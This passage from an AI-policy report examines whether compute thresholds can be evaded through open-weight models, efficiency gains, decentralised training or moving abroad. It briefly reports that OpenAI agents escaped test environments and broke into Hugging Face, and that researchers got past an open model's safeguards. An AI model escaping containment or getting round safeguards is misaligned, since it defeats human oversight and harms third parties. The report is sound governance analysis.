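| CAISI | General; cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; about 4 months |
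| *How far behind are open models?* | General | Several | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

For most purposes, three to seven months is a fair summary of the lag, but open-weight models probably lag further on tasks unlike the usual tests.

### Which of them cross the thresholds?

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used for training, but a standard rule puts it at roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count.

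Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet by Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier when it was released.

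Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Amazon would have had to train it on about 30 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 300 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Several developers have reported using between 15 and 40 trillion tokens, so Ergo is probably near the European threshold and could be above or below it. It is probably well below the American one, unless Amazon used several times as much compute for later training as for the main run.

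An open-weight model can be near the frontier and still fall outside the American state laws. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the largest training runs had probably already passed 10^26 FLOP. Further training of a base model makes this compute gap harder to interpret. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributed all of that model's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. A regulator who knew only the base model's training compute would have had no warning of the improvement.

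Downloaded models are hard to control even when they are above a compute threshold. The EU AI Act gave providers of models already on the market in August 2025, including Llama 3.1, two more years to comply. Even a regulator who finds a violation can only fine the developer or make it stop distributing the weights, and people who have already downloaded them keep their copies.

### How quickly do compute needs fall?

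Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes

1 / log10(g) years.

If the compute required falls threefold each year, work that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years. A developer could then do it without crossing California's threshold.

The actual rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The writer admits that this guess might change depending on the day. Some of the underlying methods are fragile because they fit trend lines to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of one such method could produce a rate of about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year.

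MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one of the highest serious estimates. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, looked at the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far, fitted a line for each level, and averaged the results using subjective weights. This method suits the study of leakage fairly well because it follows the developers who catch up with the least compute rather than typical ones. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on individual improvements, and Epoch AI converts the results to about 2.2-fold a year.

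| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years |
| A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | Just under 7 months |

Chips are also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, their performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If rental prices follow that trend, matching the results of a 10^26 run that costs $140 million in rented chips today would cost about $6 million after 2.1 years of threefold annual progress. At Epoch's tenfold rate, it would cost about $9 million after one year and $630,000 after two.

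If the FRONTIER Act's reviews came two years apart and compute requirements fell tenfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at one review would need only 10^24 at the next. Yet the July text allows the threshold only to be raised. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that thresholds in general must come down as efficiency rises, but that lowering them cannot work forever because dangerous training might eventually fit on a single consumer chip.

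These estimates may exaggerate how much small developers gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If many improvements work this way, someone training a small model gains less from them than a frontier company does. A threshold would then stay effective against hobbyists for longer, though not against a company that can afford 10^25 FLOP. The evidence is thin at the model sizes that matter, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the results for larger models are extrapolations.

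Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, including text that stronger models wrote. If so, the followers' efficiency depends partly on the leaders, and a rule that slowed the frontier might also slow the spread of capabilities. The usual estimates would miss this effect because they extend trends from years when nobody held the leaders back.

### The largest developers' head start

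Falling compute needs sound like a reason to give up on regulating a few large companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that they are a reason to keep doing it, at least for a while. In their model, an investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and those operations produce performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. They also let the biggest spenders get more performance for the same money and move further ahead.

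Suppose three developers have $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million to spend, and the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year. A capability that costs $1 billion today is available to the first developer now, the second in a year and the third in two years. By then, the first can build something that would cost $100 billion today. In reality, the leaders' budgets also grow. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year.

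Large developers should therefore encounter most new dangers first, so they can test for these dangers and warn others. They can also use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that rules for the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks, but only "for a time".

Pilz and colleagues describe several ways the argument can fail. A developer may not notice a dangerous capability before release. Performance on a task may also reach a ceiling, as it has for reading handwritten digits, so the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. In biology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model does little to protect against an attacker with a slightly worse one. And a specialised model may be dangerous even if it took little compute to train. They note that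 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP. Even the lower threshold that Biden's revoked order set for biological models was a thousand times higher.

The most immediate problem is that large developers sometimes publish their weights, which removes the cost of training. In the example above, the second developer would have to wait a year to train the first one's model. But open-weight models trail by only three to seven months, so it can download something similar much sooner.

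Events in 2026 tested how useful the head start is. In the spring, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Selected defenders were given access and used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), that model also has strong cyber abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the two models may not be equally capable, but the defenders' exclusive access to such abilities seems to have lasted only months.

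A head start also helps less if defenders can't get repairs to users in time. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox web browser, whose developers publish the code for a repair before ordinary users receive it. The model worked out the flaws from these repairs and produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Users were still exposed after the developers had fixed the flaws, and faster updates would have helped them more than any limit on training compute.

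### What can a small model do?

Some harms do not require a model close to the frontier. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on ordinary computers after compression. A 30-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold, so nearly all models this small fall below every threshold in force.

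Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, first measured how quickly the model size needed for a given score was falling, using more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The leaderboard averages scores over six tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. The size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Even the best model scored only 52 percent. Some developers also tune their models to do well on such tests, so the practical improvement may be smaller. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar trend at a higher level, with models that fit on a consumer graphics chip matching frontier models within a year.

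Puri then estimated what it would take to run four harmful campaigns with small models, using real cases to set the scale:

- A fraud against the networking company Ubiquiti, which lost more than $46 million in 2015, became about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees.
- A network of fake accounts that posted about 65,000 divisive messages about Brexit became the same number of generated posts.
- DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures, became about 100,000 images over a few months.
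- Telephone fraud with a cloned voice became a live conversation, with each reply ready within seconds.

Puri measured the computation that popular text, image and audio models needed on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip. Puri then ran thousands of simulations, varying model size, message length and available time, and widened the resulting ranges tenfold in each direction to allow for extra work and more efficient software. Most of each range was within the capacity of one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would exceed the highest estimate for every campaign.

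The fake-account campaign shows how little computation these jobs take. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so under Puri's assumptions, all the posts would take between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations. The European training threshold is about 17 million times the higher figure.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because ordinary users need as much computing power as criminals. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes between 10^17 and 10^18 operations, and that training a system to recommend advertisements takes ten times more. Puri also says that every legitimate task in the comparison needs more computation than every harmful campaign. That contradicts the paper's own estimate that eight hours of email screening at a large company takes at most 10^15 operations, well below the fake-account campaign. The overlap is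 still large enough to make a very low threshold unworkable.

The study shows that criminals could afford to run these campaigns, but it provides less evidence about whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough. Some evidence supports the idea, including an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. However, the original Ubiquiti and Brexit campaigns took place before modern language models existed, so the cost of writing messages may not have been what held other criminals back.

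Compute thresholds did not cause any of this. DeepNude appeared in 2019, four years before Biden's order, and people build small models because they are cheap to run. The frontier laws are meant to address catastrophic risks, not fraud or harassment. Puri's results are therefore weak evidence that a rule on the largest training runs has failed at its task, though they are a good argument for other protections, such as tests of what models can do and better defences against fraud.

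### Why people choose open-weight models

Businesses give mostly commercial reasons for using open-weight models. If avoiding safety rules were a major reason, thresholds might be driving some of the demand. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good at the work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs considered this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work.

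Market data support the price explanation. In a September comparison of leading models in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60 percent as much. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes a recurring pattern in which closed models make new tasks possible, and users save a great deal once an open-weight model can do the same tasks. The savings can be large because AI gets cheaper so quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year.

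Other users want control. Mozilla's examples include a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand that wants its recordings to stay with the communities that provided them. East African farmers use a small model to diagnose crop disease on phones without a signal. A closed model on a company's servers would not suit either group under any safety rules.

Criminals have different motives, which surveys are unlikely to capture. Puri suggests they may turn to offline models because OpenAI has detected and closed accounts used for cyberattacks. Weak safeguards also attract them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. But companies monitored their users and refused dangerous requests before any compute threshold applied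 to them, so a criminal who leaves ChatGPT for a downloaded model is mostly avoiding OpenAI's own policies.

Release approval could have a stronger effect on ordinary customers. When the White House approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, any company still waiting had a reason to try an open-weight model, even if it had no interest in avoiding safety rules. Researchers could test this by checking whether the use of open-weight models rose temporarily among companies without early access but not among those with it.

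### What Moonshot left out of Kimi

Developers can also limit the capabilities of their open-weight models. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to reduce misuse, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still above its predecessor's 33 percent.

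Moonshot is a Chinese company and largely beyond the reach of American rules, so the decision shows that developers outside those rules are sometimes careful. The same skills help people who defend software, so the decision also made the model less useful to them. The restraint was modest, since the filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the score would otherwise have gained over the predecessor's, or about a sixth of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking skill probably comes from its general ability to write and understand code, which no developer would want to remove.

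Filtering suits open-weight models because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals. Z.ai relied on weaker protection for GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models.

Moonshot and Z.ai are both Chinese companies that released their models within a few months of each other, so a difference in national law is unlikely to explain why one was more careful. Their choices affect k, the relative risk of displaced work in the leakage formula, which would be lower if users moved to Kimi than if they moved to GLM-5.3. An ordinary business might well choose Kimi, which has the higher general score. But someone looking for help with a cyberattack can download both and use whichever works better.

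## Can large training runs be spread across many small sites?

Building a new model near the frontier, unlike downloading or modifying an existing one, takes a very large training run. Developers normally carry out such runs in data centres too big to overlook. If they could instead spread a run across many small sites joined by ordinary network links, authorities might not notice it, or might not know whom to hold responsible.

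### Why the chips normally sit together

The simplest way to train one model on many chips is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to learn from. At every step, each group computes its own small changes to the parameters. The groups then exchange these changes and apply the average, so that all the copies stay identical.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, a list of updates with one two-byte number per parameter takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of one gigabit per second (0.125 gigabytes per second) takes 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes. The usual method of averaging updates across sites sends about twice that much data. On a large cluster, the calculation between exchanges may take only a few seconds, so the chips would sit idle almost all the time.

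Data centres get around this with expensive networking. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens. At 50 gigabytes per second, the 200-gigabyte list takes four seconds to send. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 this way over typical home upload speeds of 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years.

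Keeping every copy identical also means one broken chip can stop all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 chips and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

### How sites can train separately

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets sites exchange updates far less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, sets out how it works:

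1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones, which gives the direction and distance its copy has moved.
4. The sites share these differences and average them.
5. The sites apply the average to the starting copy, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds, and begin again from the result.

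With M sites, the average in step 4 is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start is the shared starting copy and θ_m is site m's copy after H steps. Simply subtracting Δ from θ_start would give the plain average of all the copies. The momentum in step 5 produces a noticeably better model.

If H is 500, the sites make the 1,600-second exchange once every 500 steps, which averages 3.2 seconds a step. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments lost only a little performance at that setting.

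Later versions remove most of the remaining wait. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, and Decoupled DiLoCo lets each site work at its own pace, so a failure at one doesn't hold up the rest. Developers can also compress the updates. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each, and saved what it left out for later rounds. The same compression would cut the exchange for the 100-billion-parameter model from 1,600 seconds to about 22.

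These savings reduce model quality, and the loss seems to grow with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result. By contrast, the Google team's method, using eight groups of chips, matched ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. But those models are tiny by frontier standards, and eight groups is far fewer than 10,000 sites.

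DiLoCo also requires every site to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, instead divides the model's layers among participants. Each computer does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. Those results would normally be too large to send quickly over a home internet connection, so Agora compresses them about a hundredfold.

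### The largest runs so far

The table lists the main training runs that developers have carried out over the internet. The compute figures are again based on six operations per parameter for each token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites | 32.7% on MMLU |
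| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved sites only | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, with up to 20 at a time | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Orion-100B (June 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 rented chips in five US data centres | Stopped after about two days because of cost |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 computers, mostly with consumer chips | Close to a data-centre run |

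MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. Consilience was still in training when Lidin and colleagues tested it, so its score may understate what the finished model could do. Orion-100B has the most parameters, but its developers trained it only to show that the system worked, using about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

Covenant-72B is therefore the real record. It slightly outscored Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, on MMLU (67.1 to 65.6 percent) with little more than half the compute, but did worse on two tests of common sense. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

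Its training compute was about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American one. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that runs of this size used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

Large companies have gone much further, with far better equipment. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across several data centres, though neither company has published the distances between them. Google has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Developers can already spread a frontier run over a few big sites, but nobody has come close to spreading one over many small sites.

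### How far could it grow?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B onwards, a decentralised run would reach the European threshold in spring 2027 and the American threshold around the end of that year. However, Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience had the year before, and the two later runs in the table were smaller.

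A lack of chips is now a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Covenant-72B's participants spent about 20 minutes of each round training and only 70 seconds exchanging updates. The batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 80 days of continuous training. At the same speed, the network's chips would need more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 46 years to reach 10^26.

Epoch AI estimated a ceiling from earlier projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their machines to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is double the European threshold but a fifth of the American one. The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's speed doesn't translate directly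 to AI training because the calculations are very different. Bitcoin, unlike Folding@home, also pays its participants. A shared training run would probably have to do the same to grow beyond what volunteers will give, and it isn't clear that anyone can do this profitably. Epoch AI expects decentralised training to remain behind the frontier for the rest of this decade.

Announced plans have been more ambitious. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's company blog post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the blockchain network that had hosted Covenant-72B. The plans followed what the post called a governance crisis on the network. If every parameter were active and the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the run would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or 250 times as many as Covenant-72B.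 A later model from the same part of the network, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion parameters.

### The total stays the same

The European Act and the American state laws count the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so spreading a run over more sites does not lower the count. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations crosses California's threshold whether it uses one building or 50.

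Spreading the work can even push a developer over a threshold. If eight sites need 1.5 times as many operations to produce an equally good model, a run that would have taken 8 × 10^25 in one data centre takes 1.2 × 10^26. (Time that chips spend waiting for data doesn't count, since an idle chip performs no operations.)

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Act and President Biden's revoked order both relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. An honest developer could still easily report its total across many sites, but spreading out a run might help a dishonest one hide it, because an inspector looking for one enormous data centre wouldn't find it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that evasion is possible in principle but that its cost rises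 steeply with scale, and recommends that governments require large clusters of chips to be registered. If small clusters became good enough for dangerous training, governments would have to watch those too, which *The Closing Window* warns would be harder and more intrusive.

Heim and Pilz think fears about decentralized training are overstated. They told Transformer (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*) that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even counting all their sites together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases even if they spread the chips across many sites.

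That is convincing for the largest runs, but less so near the European threshold. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 2,400 H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about four months, and far more than a dozen organisations could buy or rent that many chips. It may also become less convincing as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the best. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which separate computers can do with only occasional updates. Prime Intellect, which specialises in shared training, used more than 800 such computers to train its INTELLECT-2 model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the reason is unclear. The company trained its larger successor in the ordinary centralised way.

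### Who is the developer of a shared run?

Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for a run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for one in which a community contributes computers and no central body is in charge. Google is plainly the developer of a model it trains in four regions, but a fully decentralised run may have no obvious person to regulate.

The runs to date are less decentralised than their publicity suggests. Anyone could offer updates to Covenant-72B, but a validator program tested whether each update improved the model and chose at most 20 contributors for each round. Each participant also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Covenant AI and its research partners designed the model, chose the data and published the result. A company that rents chips is still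 the developer of its model, and the same is presumably true of one that borrows them from volunteers.

Pluralis-8B is a harder case, because Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has the complete model. Yet Pluralis designed the run, its software controlled which computers could join and which layers each would hold, and its servers monitored training and saved checkpoints. The company probably could not save a usable checkpoint without access to all the pieces, unless it stored them separately under different people's control. A regulator could easily identify Pluralis as the developer.

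A training run with no organiser would expose a gap in the law. California's statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". If 1,000 people each supplied an equal share of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, each would have used 1.2 × 10^23, far below the state's threshold. A court might treat the group as one developer, but it would then have to decide who owed the transparency report. In Europe, the duties fall on whoever places the model on the market, so the Commission would look for the person or group that released it. If people all over the world ran the network, there might also be nobody who could obey an order to stop.

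This gap matters little for now. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system had become fully decentralised, although some companies were aiming for it. A volunteer network that crossed the American threshold would also be exempt from the heavier state duties because it would have too little revenue, even if everyone agreed who its developer was.

### Dean Ball's argument, two years on

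In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued early on that decentralized training would defeat compute thresholds. He argued that the methods would probably improve because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese laboratories would all benefit from them. Governments were then considering rules that would make data centres check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. A customer could stay below the limit at each facility by dividing a run among several. Ball also feared that attempts to control AI would drive much of its development "into the dark".

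In 2024 nobody knew whether a training run could combine data centres with different owners or mix different kinds of chips, and Ball thought training on millions of home computers unlikely. Several of those doubts have since faded. Covenant-72B combined machines from at least 70 participants, Google has mixed two generations of its own chips in one run, and Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer hardware, though on hundreds of computers rather than millions.

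His policy prediction has been less accurate. The loophole he identified depends on a limit that applies to each facility separately. California's SB 1047, which contained such a rule, was vetoed, and the frontier laws enacted since then apply their thresholds to the training run as a whole. There is also no public example of a developer spreading out a run to escape a threshold, though this is weak evidence because such a run might well stay secret. The known distributed runs were all too small for the rules to matter, so their developers had no reason to hide them and published detailed accounts.

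### Why developers spread their runs

The largest companies' main reason to spread training across sites is electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the biggest training runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts and expected this to reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is difficult to supply in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to link its data centres with fibre.

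Google also wants to use spare and older chips and to lose less time to breakdowns. In its simulation of 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88 percent of computing time productive, compared with 58 percent for a conventional method designed to cope with failures.

Smaller developers more often mention cost and ideology. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos built Orion-100B, calculates that the 16 older A100 chips needed to hold one copy of the model rent for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant participant's eight B200s. This makes joining cheaper but not training, because the eight B200s are rated to do about 3.6 times as much work for 2.5 times the price. Orion-100B also ran at only about 65 percent of the speed of similar chips in one place. The economic case will depend on whether Macrocosmos can use otherwise idle chips, as it plans to. Nous Research, the company behind Consilience,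 gives its mission in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as "to open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence". Pluralis wants the people who contribute computers to own the resulting model together.

Of the motives Ball listed, the one he gave for Chinese developers comes closest to avoiding a rule, because American export controls force them to work with fewer advanced chips. But that pressure would come from a limit on hardware rather than a compute threshold, and no Chinese laboratory carried out any of the runs in the table.

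The timing also suggests diffusion, since Epoch AI traces the growth of decentralised training back to 2020, three years before Biden's order introduced the first American threshold. Evidence of displacement would be a developer choosing scattered sites for a run big enough to be regulated, despite the extra cost, when it could afford a single large cluster and faced no shortage of power or chips.

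## Do training runs and developers move abroad?

A developer that dislikes a rule at home could take its work to a country without one. Warnings about this usually cover four different events:

- A company relocates its headquarters and staff.
- A company stays where it is but trains its models in a foreign data centre.
- A company withholds a product from one market and sells it elsewhere.
- A foreign rival takes over work that a covered company has dropped or postponed.

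### What a move would escape

Whether a developer can avoid a law by going abroad depends on what triggers the law. The EU AI Act applies to models on the EU market, wherever the developer trained them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers two other triggers, training a model within a country's territory and having a headquarters there. The table shows what would take a model outside each kind of law.

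| Event | Law tied to sales in a market | Law tied to the developer's home | Law tied to the place of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company relocates but keeps selling everywhere | Still covered | Escapes | Escapes only if it moves the training too |
| The company trains abroad | Still covered | Still covered | Escapes |
| The company withholds the product | Escapes, in that market | Still covered | Still covered |
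| A foreign rival takes over | Escapes only if the rival stays out of the market | Escapes | Escapes, unless the rival trains there |

Moving abroad does little to free a company from EU rules if it still wants European customers. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €300 million wherever it is based.

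California's law counts computing operations wherever the chips are, so a San Francisco company that trains its model in Norway must still produce a framework and a transparency report. If the company also moved its headquarters, a court might have to decide how far California's authority extends, but the company would probably still want to do business in the state. A rule that applied only to data centres in the United States would be much easier to avoid, because a developer could rent chips abroad without moving any staff.

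A company can avoid a market-based law by withholding its product from that market, but it loses sales there. If a company earns $500 million a year, a fifth of it in Europe, staying out of Europe for three months would cost it about $25 million in sales. That is roughly 15 times The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million (about $1.6 million) for complying with the draft Act on a 10^26 FLOP model, so avoiding the paperwork would be a poor reason on its own to stay out. A company might still do so if it had hardly any European customers or expected the Commission to demand expensive changes.

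Such a withdrawal would also protect Europe less than it might seem. Someone outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European hospital's computers, and the Commission would lose its main source of influence over the developer.

### What companies have done so far

Companies threatened to leave Europe and withheld products there before any compute threshold applied. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. He dropped the threat within days. In 2024 Apple held back AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta held back a model that could interpret images after European regulators questioned its use of people's posts as training data.

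Privacy law still seems to affect when models launch in Europe. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports research that blames data protection rules for later launches of language models. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model in September 2026, after a three-month lag, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had limited its strongest cyber model to selected defenders in the spring, and that the US government took the company's best models off the market for 20 days in June. Either decision could have delayed access for Europeans, so the lag alone doesn't show a response to the AI Act.

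OpenAI lost more time because of its own safety failures. Over the summer of 2026, its agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, among other places. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which together delayed the company by weeks to months. These setbacks affected customers everywhere, so OpenAI was not withdrawing from one country to avoid its rules.

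Of these cases, only Altman's threat was directed at an AI safety law, and he did not carry it out. None involved a company moving its headquarters or training. But the record under the new rules is short. The European duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and California's law took effect only in January 2026. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the date the Act takes full effect, after amendments this year.

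Comparing a company's models above and below 10^25 FLOP could separate the threshold's effect on European launch delays from that of other European laws, since privacy and competition law apply to both groups. If, for example, the larger models reached Europe 60 days after their American launch and the smaller ones 45 days after, the threshold could explain at most about 15 days of the delay. It might explain less, because larger models also attract more attention from security agencies.

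### Where a large run could go

A developer that moved its training abroad would need data-centre capacity there. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate that capacity at the end of 2026 will be 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and about 2 in Latin America.

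That is more than enough for a run that just crosses the American threshold. At the chip speed assumed earlier, about 29,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts with cooling, or 0.3 percent of the capacity in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Ordinary servers use much of that capacity, and customers have already rented much of it, but a company willing to pay could probably find 40 megawatts.

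A frontier training run is harder to move abroad. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images and inferred that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and the blurred colours of moving fans suggested that the site was running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the chips in operation were equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

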